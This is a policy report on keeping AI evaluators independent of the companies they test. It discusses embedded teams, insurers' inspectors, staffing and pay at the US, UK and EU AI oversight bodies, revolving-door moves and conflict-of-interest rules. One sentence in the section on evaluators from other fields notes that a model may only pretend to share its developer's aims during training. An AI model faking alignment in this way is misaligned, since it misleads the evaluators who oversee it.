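Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators from outside the company periodically review an embedded team's findings. This is cheaper than replacing the whole team, and the reviewers would not have to keep working alongside the company's staff. They could rate the severity of each problem before seeing the embedded team's rating. A consistent gap between the ratings would suggest that the embedded team had become more lenient or that the reviewers had misunderstood the problems.

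A second team can correct a serious problem that the first team described too mildly, but not one the first team never wrote down. Security rules make this worse, because a company may insist that notes stay on its own computers and forbid copies. Off-site reviewers might then see only a summary by the people whose judgement they are checking. Lawyers in patent cases face a similar restriction, and examine an opponent's code on secured machines without taking copies. Reviewers of AI assessments could likewise visit for a few days to read the original evidence, without joining the first team.

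Reviewers from the same organisation would still share its need for access. If METR's management feared losing access to Anthropic, a second METR team would have the same reason for caution as the first. A reviewer from another organisation, or from a field where few people want jobs at AI companies, would be a stronger check.

### Evaluators from other fields

Security testers, accountants, lawyers and specialists in biological risk can already do parts of an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could hire specialist AI evaluators as subcontractors or form a consortium with them. Accenture is an early example of a large firm entering the field, though its commercial ties to Anthropic make it a poor test of whether outsiders are more independent.

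An embedded evaluator can learn on the job some of the expertise that outsiders are usually said to lack, namely knowledge of one company's systems. During a three-week visit to Anthropic, METR's evaluator found a weakness that METR thought would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand how tests of AI models can mislead, for instance because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims during training, and an accountant could not judge this alone.

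Embedding therefore weakens the case for recruiting a company's former employees, since access can replace some of what they know. Access doesn't replace general skill in testing AI models, which takes much longer to acquire. A sensible team might have a security tester from banking to look for gaps in monitoring and an AI researcher to judge the models' behaviour. The tester would have less reason to worry about the lab's opinion, as long as banks continued to offer good jobs.

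### Insurers who would pay for a mistake

An insurer loses money if its inspector overlooks a danger that later causes a claim. The inspector is also more likely to move to another insurer than to an AI company, so strictness could help her career. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer acted on its financial stake in safety by charging lower premiums for the best-run plants.

AI companies would first need a reason to buy insurance. An insurer that can exclude AI risks from its policies also has little reason to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude these risks, and to require explicit cover for them when buying from frontier AI companies.

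Insurance also works badly for the largest dangers, because policies limit what the insurer pays. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. The insurer would not spend $10 million on an inspection that removed the danger, even though this would save the public $500 million in expected damage. Insurers' inspectors are therefore better suited to everyday failures, such as leaks of customers' data, than to a catastrophe that would exceed any policy's limit.

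## Staffing AI regulators and public institutes

A public institute gets its money from a legislature and its orders from ministers, whereas an auditor depends on clients. If the institute has legal powers, companies can challenge its decisions in court. After a disaster, journalists and politicians will ask what it knew. Government evaluators therefore answer to more groups than auditors or safety board members do. But in the United States and Britain, they normally test unreleased models only with the companies' agreement, so they also need the companies' goodwill.

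### Budgets and salaries

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A loan from another federal fund brought its 2026 total to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has over three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

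The Institute for Progress bases its estimates of the American center's costs on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expects senior researchers to need higher pay. METR offered more than twice that salary in the advertisement mentioned earlier. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

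Most offers from Britain's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605, and a technical allowance makes up the rest, almost half of the total. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted. The package therefore suits people who plan to stay for two years better than those who might stay for twenty.

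The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, although many of them do work other than enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI. The office hired some of its technical specialists as contract staff on the Commission's ordinary pay scales. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official.

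A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from a model. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every AI provider and to declare their interests publicly. Members serve renewable two-year terms, which gives them a reason to please the Commission but not the companies.

### Moves between government and the companies

Paul Christiano has held all three kinds of oversight post. He left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2024 to join the American institute, where he designed and ran tests of leading companies' models, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Financial News, he lived with Dario Amodei in the mid-2010s, when both worked at OpenAI. None of this is evidence that he was lenient.

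The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. She oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI industry, is no longer chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the institute. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain founded the institute in 2023, now advises Anthropic. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, joined Anthropic in September 2026, according to Financial News.

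Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, then joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. The move brought OpenAI little goodwill. That same month, a senior administration official and a key adviser attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

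The largest count of such moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) found more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials working for AI companies or sitting on their boards. The group argues that companies are hiring people who may hold power in a future Democratic administration, and points out that these officials could have found other good jobs.

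The count is weak evidence about whether overseers become lenient. The list included officials whether or not they had regulated AI, and most of them probably never had. The American institute had only about 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich 2025), a talk by a Stanford philosopher who worked there. The group also defined AI companies broadly enough to include chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms. Because it searched only for people who had joined such companies, the share of senior officials who did so can't be calculated from its total.

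### An appointment that company ties ended

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the American center, but he was out within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

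If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of his ties to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the administration was treating it as an opponent. That conflict was probably the reason, rather than any fear that Burns would be lenient. A candidate from a company the administration favoured might have kept the job.

His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science and resigned after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, the center still had no permanent director, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials who told the Associated Press this asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News. They feared repercussions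 from the government rather than from the AI industry.

Critics of the new arrangement worry that the White House could soften findings to please technology companies, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. If the critics are right, an evaluator who doesn't care what companies think of her could still soften a report because her superiors care what companies think.

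### Rules on company ties

Public evaluators work under stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most private evaluators do. The table summarises the general rules for officials because none of the three bodies appears to have special rules for people who test AI.

| Body | While in the job | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Officials may not work on matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. For a year, they must usually avoid cases involving a former employer. | Officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on. The best paid may not contact their former agency on a company's behalf for a year. |
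| UK institute | Officials must declare interests that could conflict with their duties. | For up to two years, officials may need permission for a new job, and the government can impose a delay or limit lobbying. |
| EU AI Office | Officials may not handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. | For two years, officials must report new jobs. The Commission can forbid work that is related to their recent duties and conflicts with its interests. |

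The American rule on job negotiations would normally have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. But it applies only once talks begin, so it would not cover an official who tests a lab's models for two years while hoping to apply for a job there.

The one-year limit on contacting a former agency is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to staff whose pay reaches the threshold discussed earlier. Extra pay for living in an expensive city does not count towards that threshold, so the limit misses technical staff on the ordinary pay scale. Paying senior evaluators more to compete with the labs could make the limit apply to some of them.

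British disclosure rules can cover an official's family. The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had to declare his close relatives' interests as well as his own, according to DSIT, the ministry that runs the institute. His register lists his wife's investments in companies that officials judged were outside the institute's work. Clifford had to make similar declarations as an adviser, according to the UK government.

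### Testing by consent

The American center's official job is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements and is also supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that the center's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

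Reich thinks companies have their own reasons to keep the agreements. Government tests let them say that someone else checks their work, and may help protect them from liability if something goes wrong. As far as he knows, no company had withdrawn by the time he left in January 2025. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

So evaluators and companies depend on each other, which gives evaluators some room to be strict. But companies gain most from a test that finds little wrong, or finds faults they can fix before release. Reich often worried that the public would mistake the institute's narrow tests for a safety certificate. A company that expected a damaging public verdict would have much less reason to take part.

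Events in June 2026 showed how legal power can strengthen oversight. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced it to take its Fable and Mythos models offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the center and the National Security Agency told the company its changes weren't good enough, and that it made more. The models returned on 1 July.

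Transformer gives the center a smaller role and concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders. The two accounts are compatible, because politicians could have made the main decisions while technical staff judged the repairs. Either way, Anthropic could not end the tests and keep selling its models. But the power to prevent this belonged to the department, and nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

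Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluators don't have to stay on good terms with a company to get access to its models, although some may still want to work there.

### How the US drug regulator made strictness respectable

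*Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes how an agency can become powerful through its standing with several audiences. Doctors, scientists, legislators, patients, journalists and drug companies cared about different things when they judged the FDA. Carpenter distinguishes four kinds of reputation an agency can have: for doing its job well, for protecting people, for technical skill and for following proper procedures.

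The best-known episode concerns thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, was assigned the application. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and the company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The next year, a newspaper reported Kelsey's story, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers over new drugs.

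After that, a reviewer who held up a drug was following a famous example. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the public's opinion had gained weight, and the public now honoured people who raised alarms. Companies also had reason to respect the agency, because a dispute with it could damage their reputation with doctors and investors. But Carpenter traces the agency's scientific standing to well before thalidomide, so an AI institute can't expect to gain the same authority from one well-handled scandal.

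Kelsey also had advantages that most AI evaluators lack. She had the legal power to keep thalidomide off the market, and her superiors backed her. She was also publicly proved right, whereas a reviewer who delays a harmless medicine gets only complaints. Extra audiences don't always want strictness, either. In the 1980s, AIDS activists demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and the FDA changed its procedures.

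The British institute has started to build a technical reputation of this kind. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in models they released in 2026, and credited the American center with none. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, so people in government would notice if its work got worse.

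The American center finds this harder because it has lost much of its freedom to publish. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, although a joint assessment with Britain of a Chinese model appeared in July. Members of both parties in Congress have supported the center, though legislators can protect an evaluator's reputation only if they can see the evaluator's work. Senator Budd's office praised the value of the center's public findings in a letter, and Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to explain the restrictions and the loss of two directors.

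Evaluators may also want the respect of other researchers. Reich argues that AI researchers earn status mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and wants people who care about safety to help govern those conferences. He also asked his listeners to name an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm without breaking the law. By contrast, he said, conferences and journals shut out the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. If AI researchers enforced norms in this way, an evaluator could gain their respect by exposing a careless company.

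### A public career worth having

The fictional civil servant near the start of this report did not depend on the industry while he planned to stay in government. Good careers in government could put more evaluators in his position. In the worked example, an overseer who gave less weight to a hostile industry's opinion reported dangers sooner, but the calculation assumed that everyone else would blame her for hiding them. That result would not hold if her prospects depended on a minister who wanted only good news.

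Higher pay is affordable by government standards, but not on the American center's present budget. If the center employed 100 technical staff, raising their salaries from $195,200 to the bottom of the range METR advertised would cost about $20.7 million a year. That is slightly more than the entire $20 million a year in a House bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, but about a quarter of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the center needs.

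Governments may not have to match the labs' pay, because some people will accept less money for important work if the job is secure. In February 2025, most of the American institute's staff were still on probation, which typically lasts for the first year, and so were exposed to layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). An evaluator who could lose her post after the next election has good reason to keep a lab interested in hiring her. The House bill would help by making the center harder to abolish.

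Promotion matters as well as starting pay. A researcher who can rise only by becoming a manager may leave for an industry lab to keep doing research. A public institute could create senior research posts with pensionable salaries, let their holders publish, and promote people partly for serious findings that other evaluators confirmed. Rewarding people only for the number of faults they find would encourage false alarms.

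### Borrowed staff and recruits from other fields

Kratsios wants talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty". Short postings bring in current knowledge, but their effect on independence depends on where people go afterwards. American law lets universities and foundations pay for people to work as government employees. Stanford lent Reich to the institute this way. He had a tenured job to return to, so he did not need AI companies to hire him, though he might still have cared what they thought of him.

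A company employee on loan is in a very different position. Under another federal scheme, the US Tech Force, companies such as Meta, Oracle and Palantir would lend staff to the government and guarantee their old jobs back, according to PYMNTS. That may be harmless if the employee repairs a government website, but a Meta employee who tested Meta's models would be checking the work of the people who decide her next promotion. If she tested Google's models, she might be too harsh on a competitor. Nuclear inspections by staff on loan from plant operators seem to have worked well, but in that industry the other operators wanted to know about dangerous plants.

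Borrowed staff could train permanent staff and design tests without judging any company's results. The Institute for Progress regards temporary assignments as a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal version of the center. Permanent staff would also remember what companies had promised in earlier assessments, which someone on a one-year posting would have to learn from the files.

Recruits from nuclear power, aviation, finance or national security have careers to go back to, and many know how to investigate an accident or challenge a company's safety case. Beaumont, for example, has a background in intelligence. The Institute for Progress expects other departments to help the center design tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, where a weapons specialist may be more useful than another machine-learning researcher. Like outsiders on an embedded team, these recruits would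 still need to work with AI researchers. Some would also bring their own loyalties, since a security agency might care more about whether a model is useful to spies than whether it gives the public bad medical advice.

### Keeping the few people who can do the work

Strict limits on later employment could drive away the experts governments most need. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and a ban on working for AI companies after leaving government would make public service even less attractive to them. The federal one-year restriction, which only stops former officials from contacting their old agency, seems to deter few people from government work, but a ban on taking jobs at AI companies would probably deter many more.

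A government could pay evaluators to wait before joining a lab they had recently tested. If 15 of the center's 100 technical staff left for such labs each year, and each received a full year's salary of $195,200 while waiting, this would cost about $2.9 million a year. The pay would not fully compensate them for the delay, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly and the company's shares might rise in value before they joined. Six months might therefore be a better compromise for junior staff, with a year or more for whoever signed the findings.

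Rules about past employment should be narrower still. When Burns was removed, the center lost a director with experience at two leading labs, and a ban on everyone with such experience would deprive its technical teams of similar expertise. The existing one-year rule lets a former Anthropic researcher test Google's models immediately while colleagues handle Anthropic's. It works less well for a director, who would have to stay out of decisions about one of the center's most important subjects.
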